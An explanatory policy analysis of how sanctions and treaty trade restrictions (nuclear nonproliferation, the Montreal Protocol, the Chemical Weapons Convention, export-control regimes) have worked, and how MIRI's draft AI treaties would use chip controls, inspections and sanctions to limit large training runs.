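### Nuclear programmes that never started

Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that the threat of US sanctions has stopped countries from starting nuclear weapons programmes. In 1976 and 1977 Congress passed laws that cut off aid to countries that imported certain equipment for making bomb fuel. In Miller's view, these laws made the threat credible, and leaders began to weigh the risk before starting a programme.

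Countries that depended heavily on the United States for trade, aid or military protection had the most to lose from sanctions, so they held back from seeking nuclear weapons. The governments that sought them anyway were isolated and had little to lose, and sanctions on them usually failed. If Miller is right, imposed nuclear sanctions have a low success rate partly because the threat of sanctions had already deterred the countries most vulnerable to them.

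Nicholas Miller of Brown University reports that nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have done so since. Miller tested whether the threat of sanctions deters such programmes, using statistics on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, a new collection of US nuclear sanctions cases, and histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes. Miller found that countries that depended more on the United States were less likely to start a programme.

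Other changes could explain the decline. The NPT came into force in 1970, and the main suppliers of nuclear technology tightened their export rules after India's first test in 1974. These changes affected independent countries too, so they do not easily explain why dependent ones abstained more often. US military protection is harder to rule out as an explanation, because many dependent countries had it and so had less need for a bomb. The United States could also threaten to withdraw that protection, so it is difficult to separate the effect of the threat from the effect of the protection itself.

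Scholars who reviewed Miller's later book for ISSF, a forum on international security, were largely persuaded that US sanctions had limited the spread of nuclear weapons.

### South Korea, Taiwan and Pakistan

South Korea's president, Park Chung Hee, began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops from the country. He planned to buy a French *reprocessing* plant, which would separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials warned that the purchase would endanger the wider alliance as well as loans for nuclear power stations. Canada also put pressure on Park. South Korea cancelled the plant in January 1976, and the CIA later reported that Park had suspended the weapons programme in December 1976.

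Pape counts this as a success for sanctions, though he thinks the reasons for South Korea's decision are unclear. The country relied on American troops to deter North Korea, so the threat to the alliance may have mattered more than the loans.

Taiwan began its nuclear weapons programme after China's first nuclear test in 1964. Under US pressure, it promised in 1976 to stop reprocessing. Pape rejects this case because Taiwan broke the promise. The United States forced it to close some facilities in 1977, but Taiwan resumed work in secret in the 1980s. The programme ended in 1988, after a senior nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA defected and American officials made Taiwan shut its main research reactor. Taiwan depended on the United States at least as much as South Korea did, but the threat worked only when the Americans could see what Taiwan was doing.

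Both programmes began before the laws of 1976 and 1977, so they are better evidence that pressure can stop a dependent country's existing programme than that it prevents new ones.

Pakistan also started its nuclear weapons program early, in 1972, after losing a war with India. It depended less on the United States, and India's nuclear test in 1974 gave it a stronger motive. The United States cut off aid in 1979 because Pakistan was building an enrichment plant. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan's help to arm the Afghan resistance. In 1981 Congress waived the sanctions, and the United States offered Pakistan $3.2 billion in aid.

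A 1985 law made US aid to Pakistan conditional on the president certifying each year that the country had no nuclear device. Presidents Reagan and Bush certified this until 1989, despite growing evidence about Pakistan's nuclear programme. Bush stopped in 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, and the United States cut off aid again, but by then Pakistan could build a bomb.

Pakistan tested nuclear devices in May 1998, two weeks after India did. US law required sanctions on both, including restrictions on farm exports. According to Hufbauer and colleagues, Congress let the president waive the sanctions for a year because the United States stood to lose large grain sales to Pakistan when prices were already low. Pakistan had good reason to expect that the United States would punish it only when the United States didn't need Pakistan for something more urgent.

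### A simple model of deterrence

Suppose that a government is deciding whether to break an agreement. Let *G* be what it would gain, *q* the chance that others detect the violation in time, *s* the chance that they then impose the promised penalty, and *L* the loss from that penalty. The government does better by breaking the agreement if:

G > q × s × L

The right-hand side is the expected penalty, or the strength of the deterrent. The numbers below are invented, and the gain and loss are in the same arbitrary units.

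| Situation | q | s | L | Deterrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.5 | 10 | 4 |
| Perfect detection | 1.0 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Coalition more likely to act | 0.8 | 0.9 | 10 | 7.2 |
| Heavier penalty | 0.8 | 0.5 | 18 | 7.2 |

A government that expects to gain 6 would break the agreement in the first two situations but not in the last two. Raising the chance of action from 0.5 to 0.9 deters as much as making the penalty 80 per cent heavier. It may be easier, because heavier penalties usually cost the coalition more, which can make its members less willing to impose them.

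In this example, better inspection helps less than making the coalition more likely to act, because detection is already good and the coalition acts only half the time. In Taiwan, the problem was more often detection. In Pakistan, the United States knew enough to act in 1979 but had a reason not to for most of the next decade.

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were no more likely than others to seek nuclear weapons. The model helps explain this surprising finding, because these programmes attract monitoring, which raises *q*, and make countries more vulnerable to sanctions, which raises *L*. An AI agreement that supplied its members with chips under inspection could have the same two effects, though the chips would also shorten a cheater's breakout time.

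The model assumes that leaders think about what the other side will do, and there is some evidence against this. Morgan and Kobayashi (2021) tested a more detailed bargaining model in *Talking to the Hand*. It predicts that threats work better when sanctions would do the sender little harm and when the sender cares strongly about the issue, since both make the threat more believable. They found no support for these predictions, although they agree that threats often work.

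The evidence that *L* matters is stronger. In the data published with *Success of Economic Sanctions Threats*, threats worked much better when the sanctions would cost the target more. Morgan and Kobayashi's result is a reason not to rely too heavily on *s*, but it comes from a broad mix of disputes, many of them about trade. Leaders may think harder about the response before starting a nuclear programme than they do in those disputes.

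### When the penalty comes too late

A distant loss usually worries a government less than an immediate one, especially if its leaders may be out of office by then. Suppose that a loss counts for 20 per cent less with each year of delay. If the penalty arrives after three years, the deterrent of 7.2 becomes:

7.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 3.7

This is less than the original 4, so the delay has cancelled out the benefit of a more determined coalition.

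The violation can also succeed before the penalty starts to hurt. The government then keeps what it gained, whatever happens next. Other countries may also become less willing to confront it, as they may be with a state that has acquired nuclear weapons, or may decide that punishing it no longer serves a purpose. Both *s* and *L* would then be lower than the government's opponents had threatened.

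Sanctions are slow even when they work. Hufbauer and colleagues found that the successful sanctions they studied lasted 4.4 years on average, and the failures 8.4 years. They recommend imposing sanctions at full strength from the start, because gradual pressure gives the target time to find other suppliers and rally its people. But they note that ambitious goals usually require a coalition, which takes time to assemble. A treaty could avoid much of this delay if its members agreed on the penalties before anyone broke the rules.

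### Making the coalition more likely to act

After a violation, each member of a coalition has a reason to let the others bear the cost of punishing it. Automatic penalties, such as snapback sanctions or the aid cutoffs in US nuclear laws, make it harder for members to avoid taking part. But if inspectors make a mistake, an automatic penalty may hit a government that has done nothing wrong. Lawmakers can also rewrite an automatic penalty when it becomes inconvenient, as US lawmakers did in Pakistan's case.

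Sanctions often cost the sender's economy little as a whole but hurt a few industries badly. Hufbauer and colleagues compare this to an unfair tax on those industries to pay for foreign policy. In 1980 the United States restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union after the invasion of Afghanistan. The strong political backlash led Congress in 1985 to limit embargoes aimed at farm goods to 60 days unless it voted to extend them. Compensation from a common fund would give such industries less reason to lobby against sanctions. The fund could also help members whose industries lose supplies through retaliation, as carmakers did when China restricted rare earths.

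Exemptions weaken the penalty and make the next threat less believable. A 1996 US law threatened to penalize foreign companies that invested in Iranian oil and gas, but the government waived the sanctions for European companies. Iran therefore still had access to Western money and oilfield technology. Some flexibility is useful, for example to allow sales of medicine. A treaty could list such exceptions in advance and require a vote of the members for any others, so that one government could not excuse a violator whose help it needed.

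### Why compliance has to pay

A threat works only if the government believes that it can avoid the penalty by complying. Suppose that there is a chance *r* that the coalition would impose the same loss on a government that kept the agreement, perhaps because of another dispute. Breaking the agreement then adds less to the risk, and the deterrent becomes:

(q × s − r) × L

With the stronger coalition in the example and an *r* of 0.3, this is:

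(0.8 × 0.9 − 0.3) × 10 = 4.2

An unreliable promise of relief would therefore undo almost all the benefit of raising *s* from 0.5 to 0.9. Iran lost the sanctions relief it had been promised when the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018.

Sanctions relief must also benefit the target in practice. Banks and companies may stay away after sanctions end because they are unsure what the law allows or expect the sanctions to return. Miller (2019) recommends making relief prompt and meaningful, with government export credits and clearer rules for business. He also advises against withholding relief until the target gives way on many other issues. He argues that the United States may sometimes have to lift sanctions unrelated to a government's nuclear programme to give it enough reason to restrain the programme.

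Domestic politics can make American promises of sanctions relief less credible. A reviewer in ISSF's discussion of Miller's book asked whether Congress's support for nonproliferation could survive party polarisation, given how readily Trump abandoned his predecessor's deal with Iran. Other governments know that an American president can reverse a promise of relief within a few years, while a country that has dismantled its nuclear programme may need much longer to rebuild it.

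## How have other treaties used trade restrictions?

When rules become inconvenient, a government finds it harder to drop those written into a treaty than its own threats and promises, because it has to persuade the other members to change them or leave. Several treaties and less formal arrangements restrict trade to keep dangerous goods from outsiders, to give outsiders a reason to join, or both.

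The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful example. It limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the part of the atmosphere that blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and electronics factories. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol.

### The Montreal Protocol's trade bans

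If only some countries had cut their use of CFCs, factories could have moved to the others. The protocol's fourth article, which the UN Environment Programme publishes as UNEP's *Article 4*, deals with this by restricting trade with non-Parties. Members must:

- ban imports of the main CFCs from non-Parties (since 1990) and exports to them (since 1993);
- ban imports from non-Parties of listed products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners;
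- discourage exports to non-Parties of technology for making or using the chemicals, and give no new subsidies or credit for exports that would help non-Parties make them.

Members may trade in the banned chemicals and products with a country outside the ozone treaty if their joint meeting finds that the country fully complies with the treaty's limits and has supplied data to show this. The bans therefore penalise countries for harming the ozone layer rather than for staying outside the treaty.

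Members of the Montreal Protocol have added more chemicals to it over the years. A state that hasn't accepted the limits on a new chemical counts as a non-member for trade in that chemical, even if it joined the protocol long ago. An AI agreement could use the same rule each time it tightened its limits.

The original export rule was weaker. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), a study by an organisation of mostly rich countries, explains that at first only developing members had to stop exporting to outsiders. Other members faced an accounting penalty. The protocol limits each country's consumption, which it defines as:

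consumption = production + imports − exports

From 1993, Parties to the Montreal Protocol could no longer subtract exports to non-Parties when calculating their consumption of controlled substances. Suppose a country made 100 tonnes, imported none and exported 30, of which 20 went to non-Parties. Its calculated consumption would rise from 70 tonnes to 90, giving it a reason to persuade those non-Parties to join.

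Members also considered banning goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained them, and dropped the idea in 1993 on expert advice. Factories used CFCs to make a huge range of goods, and a circuit board cleaned with them carries no detectable trace. Customs officers would have the same difficulty identifying software written by a forbidden AI system.

### Why joining became self-reinforcing

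Protecting the ozone layer benefits every country, including those that do nothing, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that the Montreal Protocol's trade bans overcame this problem. The threat to restrict trade with non-members was believable because the bans also served members' own interests, by stopping production from moving to non-members. In Barrett's account, the threat worked without members ever having to carry it out.

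The threat also grew as the protocol gained members. An outsider loses little if a few countries stop trading with it, but a lot if most of them do. Suppose there are 100 identical countries, and that trade in the affected goods is worth 1 unit to a country for each partner it has. Giving up CFCs costs 30 units. Members trade only with members, and outsiders only with outsiders. If *k* other countries have joined, a country does better by joining if:

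k − 30 > 99 − k, so k > 64.5

In this example, which uses invented numbers, every remaining country wants to join the treaty once 65 others have joined. Below that number, even existing members would do better outside. If a fund pays 20 units of the 30-unit cost, the tipping point falls to 55. This shows why a trade ban and financial help can work better together than either would alone.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, point out that the protocol set a minimum level of participation with such a tipping point in mind. It could not take effect until at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation*, used ratification dates to estimate how countries influenced one another, and Barrett and Dannenberg cite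 this work as showing that early ratifications caused later ones.

South Korea is the best individual example of a country that trade restrictions may have pushed to join the Montreal Protocol. According to the OECD, it could probably have made all the CFCs it needed. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the protocol's members were still considering a ban on imports from non-members of goods made with CFCs. South Korea joined in 1992, a year before the members abandoned that ban as unworkable. It had other reasons to join, including a ten-year grace period for developing countries.

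The trade bans did not persuade India and China, which refused to join without financial help. The two countries had nearly 40 per cent of the world's population and expected to need many more refrigerators. India was planning to expand its production of CFCs, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. In 1990 the rich members agreed to create a fund, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if India and China joined. Both did, and by mid-2007 contributions had reached $2.27 billion.

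Retaliation could have spoiled this. In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, linking trade to another goal is more likely to fail if outsiders can impose tariffs of their own. In their laboratory experiment with volunteers, groups tried linkage less often when it needed a majority large enough to reach the tipping point than when any one player could start it, but they failed less often and did better overall. These results favour gathering enough members before a trade ban starts, especially if the target could respond as China did with rare earths.

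### Did cheap substitutes do the work?

Critics of this account say the protocol succeeded because CFCs were easy to give up. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) argues that the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had. US government analysts expected ozone loss to cause more than five million extra deaths from skin cancer by 2165. American chemical companies began to support international limits in 1986, apparently because they had made progress on substitutes they could sell.

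Substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals were not ready when the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) compares US patents that mentioned any of 14 promising substitutes with patents on similar chemicals unrelated to ozone. Patents on the substitutes rose by about 400 per cent after 1987, or by 135 per cent using another statistical method. The rise was gradual, which suggests that companies had not been hiding finished inventions. Chemists already knew the molecules, but companies still had to test their safety and adapt equipment to them. The protocol therefore seems to have helped make the substitutes cheap, though Dugoua's results can't separate the effect of the trade bans from that of the limits on production.

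Barrett concedes that conditions were "unusually favourable", partly because the companies that made CFCs were also best placed to make the replacements. Methyl bromide, a pesticide used on strawberries and tomatoes, was harder to replace. *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out versus the delayed methyl bromide phase-out* contrasts its delayed phase-out with the "best-case scenario" that CFC producers enjoyed. The trade bans could do little about the delay because they put pressure on countries outside the treaty, while the countries that wanted to keep using the pesticide were members.

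The trade bans probably mattered most for countries that joined after the largest economies had decided to act, so they are weak evidence that losing trade would persuade a major power to give up something it values highly. An AI company that abandoned superintelligence also might have nothing as valuable to sell instead.

The threat of exclusion still influences companies. The 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol covers hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs but warm the climate. *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* (2026) reports that 163 countries and the European Union have ratified it. Its ban on trading these chemicals with countries that have not ratified is not due to start until 2033. American companies want to avoid losing foreign markets, even though their government plans to delay the rules.

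### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. It restricts trade according to how dangerous a chemical is and how much industry needs it:

- Schedule 1 covers nerve agents such as sarin and other chemicals with few peaceful uses. Members may not trade them with outsiders at all.
- Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas that is also useful in inks and dyes. Members had three years to end their trade with outsiders, until April 2000.
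- Schedule 3 includes phosgene, which the plastics industry needs in large quantities. Members may export it to an outsider only if the government there certifies that the use is peaceful and that nobody will re-export it.

The Schedule 2 ban influenced American politics before it took effect. The US chemical industry's trade association estimated that companies could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out, and it lobbied for ratification. The Senate approved the convention five days before it came into force. The threatened loss of trade helped overcome domestic opposition, but it did not have to change military policy because the United States had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons.

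The convention also allows penalties against members. At their annual conference, members can suspend a violator's rights, recommend "collective measures" (which can include sanctions), and take the most serious cases to the Security Council. If they cannot reach consensus, they decide by a two-thirds vote, so no single country can block a decision.

Syria was the first member to face these penalties. In April 2021 the conference suspended its voting rights by 87 votes to 15, four years after the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah with sarin and chlorine. In November 2023 it recommended that members stop supplying Syria with certain chemicals and production equipment. The conference could act despite Russia's opposition, but it acted slowly, and its recommendation did not bind members.

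The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* treats unsupervised AI chips much like Schedule 1 chemicals.

### Nuclear supplies and the exception for India

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) restricts nuclear trade with non-members but does not ban it. Under Article III.2, members may supply nuclear material, and equipment specially designed to process or produce it, to a country not recognised as a nuclear-weapon state only if inspectors can monitor the material. A non-member could therefore buy a reactor and operate it under inspection while making bomb material at another site.

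In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on common export rules. In 1992 the group began requiring buyers to accept inspections at all their nuclear sites, which Article III.2 of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not explicitly require. The group's rules are not legally binding, and each government issues its own export licences.

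The supply of AI chips should be easier to control in one respect, because it depends on fewer manufacturers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each item on the group's list of dual-use goods. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers.

The group's hardest test came in 2005, when the United States, one of its founders, offered India civilian nuclear trade. The United States wanted closer relations with India, partly as a counterweight to China. India had never joined the NPT and refused to open all its sites to inspection, so the deal required the group to change its rules. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand objected but gave way under American pressure, and the group approved a waiver in September 2008. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 reactors under inspection and repeated its promise not to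 test nuclear weapons. It kept its weapons and could use the other eight reactors to make more.

The Montreal Protocol exempts non-members from its trade restrictions only if they meet the same limits as members. India got many of the nuclear trade benefits of NPT membership without giving up its weapons, which made membership less valuable to countries that had given up the option of nuclear weapons. The exception for India also made other exceptions harder to oppose. Pakistan asked for the same treatment, and China went on to build more reactors there, claiming an older agreement covered them.

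Requiring consensus is meant to make exceptions difficult, since any member can refuse, but in India's case a powerful government pressed the objectors one by one. A treaty could make such pressure less effective by requiring an outside body to confirm that a country has met fixed conditions before it receives an exception.

### CoCom and its successor

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc, and later China, through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). CoCom had a small office in Paris but no treaty. Its members kept common lists of arms, nuclear goods and advanced civilian technology, including computers and machine tools. A member government generally needed every other member's consent before letting a company sell a listed item to a communist country.

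CoCom still depended on each government to police its own companies. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could shape submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computers that controlled them. Toshiba Machine got its export licences by describing the machines as a simpler model that the rules allowed.

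CoCom learned of the sale in 1985, when an employee of a Japanese trading company wrote to it. Japan's government investigated but at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denials. It acted in 1987, after the United States produced more evidence. A Japanese court fined the company 2 million yen, or about $16,000, for a sale worth about $17 million. The US Congress imposed much harsher penalties, banning imports from Toshiba Machine and federal purchases of Toshiba's products for three years.

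US officials said the machines had helped make Soviet submarines quieter and harder to track, although the Soviet navy had started quietening them earlier. One dishonest licence application had been enough to get around the whole alliance's export controls. Japan later tightened its export law and increased its penalties.

CoCom's members shared an enemy, and many relied on American protection. They disbanded it after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1996 a larger group of countries set up the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. It has 42 members, including Russia but not China. Members agree on common lists and tell one another about some of the sales they approve or refuse, but each government decides what to license and none can block another's sale.

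Changes to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists need consensus, so Russia can block controls aimed at its own army. Since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, it has held up many proposed changes. Other members have worked around it by adopting matching national controls. In September 2024, for example, the United States restricted exports of quantum computers and some advanced chipmaking tools, but exempted exports to countries with equivalent rules. An AI agreement that included both the United States and China would need a way to update its lists of restricted chips without giving either country a veto.

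### The veto and trade law

The UN Security Council can order sanctions that bind every UN member, including those that haven't joined the relevant treaty. Each of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto an order. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions over Syria's use of chemical weapons, so it later mattered that the Chemical Weapons Convention's own conference could act against Syria. Because a permanent member can also veto sanctions against itself, the Council is least useful against the United States and China, the countries most able to build superintelligence. The snapback procedure used for Iran avoids a veto, but all five permanent members have to allow it in advance.

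Without a Council order, members of an AI agreement would have to consider world trade law. The World Trade Organization's main agreement on goods generally forbids export bans and requires WTO members to treat one another equally. Countries that join an AI agreement can accept restrictions on trade with one another, but a WTO member outside the agreement can still file a complaint.

The security exception in Article XXI would be the members' main defence. It allows a government to take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security in certain cases, including in wartime, during an "emergency in international relations", or when the trade supplies a military. Another clause allows any action a government takes to meet its UN Charter obligations to maintain peace, so a Security Council order would remove most of the legal problem.

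Governments disagree about who decides whether the national security exception in WTO rules applies. The United States says each government judges for itself. A WTO panel rejected that view in 2019, in a case about Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing its territory. The panel ruled that it could check whether an emergency existed, and found that one did. In 2022, another panel ruled against US tariffs on steel and aluminium because it found no such emergency.

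A ban on selling AI chips to countries outside the agreement would probably be easy to defend on security grounds, because armies use them. Banning imports of a violator's cars or clothes as punishment would be harder to connect to security, unless the violation itself counted as an emergency.

A government that lost a WTO case used to risk retaliatory tariffs. In a case Barrett describes, the WTO ruled against steel tariffs that the US introduced in 2002. The European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, such as citrus fruit from Florida, and President George W. Bush withdrew the steel tariffs before the EU imposed its own. But the WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses can now block a ruling by appealing. China filed a WTO complaint against the US chip controls in December 2022, and the controls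 remain. Trade law is therefore more likely to give a targeted country grounds for complaint or retaliation than to stop a determined coalition from restricting trade.

The table compares the five regimes:

| Regime | Who is denied what | Who decides | What members gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Non-Parties that don't meet the limits: ozone-damaging chemicals and a market for them | The meeting of members decides whether an outsider complies | Trade with other members; money for developing countries |
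| Chemical Weapons Convention | Non-Parties: the more dangerous listed chemicals | The treaty sets the bans; the conference can recommend measures against violators by a two-thirds vote | Trade in listed chemicals; help if attacked with chemical weapons |
| NPT and Nuclear Suppliers Group | Countries that refuse inspections: nuclear material and equipment | The group sets rules by consensus; each government issues licences | Access to peaceful nuclear technology |
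| CoCom | Communist countries: arms and advanced technology | All members, each with a veto over exceptions | Security against a shared enemy; less fear that allies would take lost sales |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | No fixed target: arms and sensitive technology that a member chooses not to export | Each government; changes to the lists need consensus | Information about other members' sales and refusals |

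## How would proposed AI agreements use these tools?

Researchers have drafted several agreements that would restrict trade in AI chips, but governments have not negotiated any of them. The two most detailed drafts come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). One accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that ASI built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues published the other later that year, in November.

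Both drafts are illustrative. MIRI's writers admit they are not experts in international law, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge governments did not yet have the political will for such an agreement. The drafts share much of their wording but differ sharply on who would make the decisions.

### What the MIRI drafts prohibit

Both drafts set limits on training, measured in FLOP:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
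- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP for further training of an existing model.
- Anyone planning a run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must report it first and accept monitoring.
- Smaller runs need no permission.

MIRI's proposed agreement would generally limit training runs to 10^24 FLOP, a level companies had already passed. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than that by mid-2025. They chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and because better algorithms will make each FLOP more productive. Officials could allow larger runs for uses they considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

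Inspectors can only enforce these limits if they know where the chips are. Members would therefore have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared, monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues chose 16 to fit the training limits. They assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers and run at half their top speed. The time to reach the reporting threshold is then:

10^22 ÷ (16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about 7 days

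Somebody with an undeclared cluster of the permitted size could break the reporting rule in a week, but reaching the prohibited 10^24 FLOP would take a hundred times as long, or two years. The difficulty is finding clusters that are slightly too large. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite hard to find.

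Under both drafts, unauthorised development above the limits counts as an attempt to build ASI. Members would only have to prove that a training run was too large, not what the developer wanted it for.

### Who could buy chips and machines

Members could sell AI chips only with authorisation from the treaty's technical staff, who would track each sale. The starting point for each decision would depend on the goods and the buyer:

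| Goods | Buyer in a member state | Buyer outside the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval | Presumption of denial |
| Equipment for making AI chips | No presumption; officials assess the risk | Presumption of denial |
| Other advanced chips and the equipment to make them | No restriction | Authorisation required |

The commentary published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains why equipment gets stricter treatment than chips. An AI chip is typically useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep making new ones for much longer. A country could join the agreement, use imported machines to build a chip industry, and then leave. Officials would therefore have to consider the risk of the buyer's government withdrawing as well as the risk of diversion.

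The rule on other advanced chips covers far more trade than the rule on AI chips. The drafts define an advanced chip as one made with a 28-nanometre process or finer, which includes the processors in modern phones and laptops. Officials could let this trade continue, since the drafts do not require them to presume denial, but they would have the power to cut off much of a non-member's electronics industry. That threat would be a stronger reason to join than the loss of AI chips alone. Carrying it out would also hurt many people who have nothing to do with AI, and give their governments a reason to retaliate.

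The presumption of approval would be a large change for China, which cannot legally import the best American chips. But neither draft requires members to sell chips, so the United States could join and keep its export controls. China would then gain much less by accepting inspections.

Non-members could still rent chips in member countries, where inspectors would check for forbidden training runs. This is more permissive than the US rule of November 2026, which requires licences for chips that serve many Chinese customers remotely. If monitoring proved too weak, members could ban non-members from renting chips or even from using AI models online.

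The version by Scher and colleagues would also let the agreement's governing council cap the number of AI chips made each year. Members could replace old chips and expand modestly, but could not stockpile enough to shorten their breakout time. In both drafts, a factory whose output inspectors could not track would have to stop making AI chips. If members could not prevent smuggling, they could ban all production of new AI chips, but they would then lose the benefits of those chips for permitted uses.

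Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would not accept it signing the treaty as a state. If officials treated Taiwan as an outsider, they would by default block sales of the machines its factories need. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear sites. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it lets international inspectors into those sites under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

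### From a complaint to sanctions

A member that suspected another of cheating would first ask for an explanation. The accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the accuser could ask the council for a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Once the council approved the inspection, the host government would have to open the site within 24 hours, and foreign officials could search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime.

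If the council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware or call for sanctions. It could also recommend what the drafts call "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres.

Members should treat these actions as a last resort. The drafts list four measures that would normally come before them:

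- trade restrictions or economic sanctions;
- restrictions on assets;
- visa bans;
- an appeal to the UN Security Council.

Members could skip these steps in an emergency or if time was short. The drafts don't specify how severe the sanctions should be or how long members should wait for them to work. The council could only "call for" sanctions, so each government would still decide whether to impose them. The export controls on non-members would be standing obligations, but penalties for a member that cheated would depend on whether other members were willing to bear the cost at the time.

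The drafts have stricter rules for ending the use of force than for ending sanctions. A member that took a Protective Action would have to state publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and it would have to stop once the council certified that the dangerous activity had ended. No such rules apply to sanctions, although Iran's experience suggests that a government needs to know what it must do to get them lifted. A revised draft could easily apply the same rules to both.

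### Rules for countries that never agreed

Critics object that members would be enforcing rules against countries that never accepted them. Treaties do not normally bind states that have not joined. The objection is weak against the export controls, since a government doesn't need a foreign buyer's consent to refuse a sale. It is more serious for sanctions, and more serious still for military strikes.

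Scher and colleagues argue that ASI built anywhere would threaten everyone, so stopping it would be self-defence. Both drafts cite Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense, so the argument depends on a broad view of when a state may act first. Governments that shared MIRI's view of the danger might accept the argument, but those that had stayed out of the agreement because they doubted the danger probably would not.

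Scher and colleagues also expect few countries to stay out, because they think a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly every other state through influence, security benefits and access to AI infrastructure. A country that stayed out could lose its chip supply and risk an attack on its data centres. This pressure might well lead many governments to sign, but they would not necessarily believe in the rules.

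### A council of fifteen or of two

In the book's draft, every member has a vote at an annual conference, and a council of 15 makes most of the decisions about enforcement. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the council starts with only the United States and China:

| Decision | The book's draft | The November 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the council | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members | The United States and China, with others possibly added later |
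| Finding a violation or calling for sanctions | Majority | Consensus |
| Approving a challenge inspection | Majority | Consensus |
| Approving sales of chipmaking equipment between members | Treaty officials | Consensus |
| Amending the treaty | Any member can block | Consensus of the council |

The Security Council's permanent members would have guaranteed seats on the larger council but no veto. If all 15 members voted, eight could find the United States or China in violation and call for sanctions. The ten elected members could therefore do this even if all five permanent members objected. This would avoid the veto, which has weakened UN enforcement, but it would give the United States and China a strong reason not to join.

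In the November version, either country could block an inspection on its own territory or a finding that it had cheated. Scher and colleagues defend the smaller council by arguing that the two countries lead the world in AI and that fewer decision-makers can adapt the agreement faster. Their design relies on measures outside the council to restrain the two countries. The United States and China would each run a separate verification effort and receive all the information treaty officials collected. Any member with credible evidence could also take Protective Actions without asking the council. If China concluded that the United States was cheating, it would have to impose its own sanctions or organise a group of willing states, much as it would without a treaty.

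Under the consensus rule for equipment, China could block the sale of a Dutch lithography machine to a factory in Arizona, just as the United States could block one to a factory in Shanghai. The rule would treat both countries equally, but the United States and its allies would give a rival a say over trade that they now control themselves.

The November version would give smaller countries more grounds for complaint. A French or Indian laboratory planning a run above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The two governments could also amend the treaty without other members' votes. They could invite other governments to join their discussions, but not to vote.

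The ban on large training runs would at least apply to every member, whereas the NPT lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons. But it would still leave countries in unequal positions, because the owners of models already trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, many of them American or Chinese, could go on using them, while a country without such a model could no longer train one. Open-weight models would reduce this disadvantage, because anybody with enough chips could run them.

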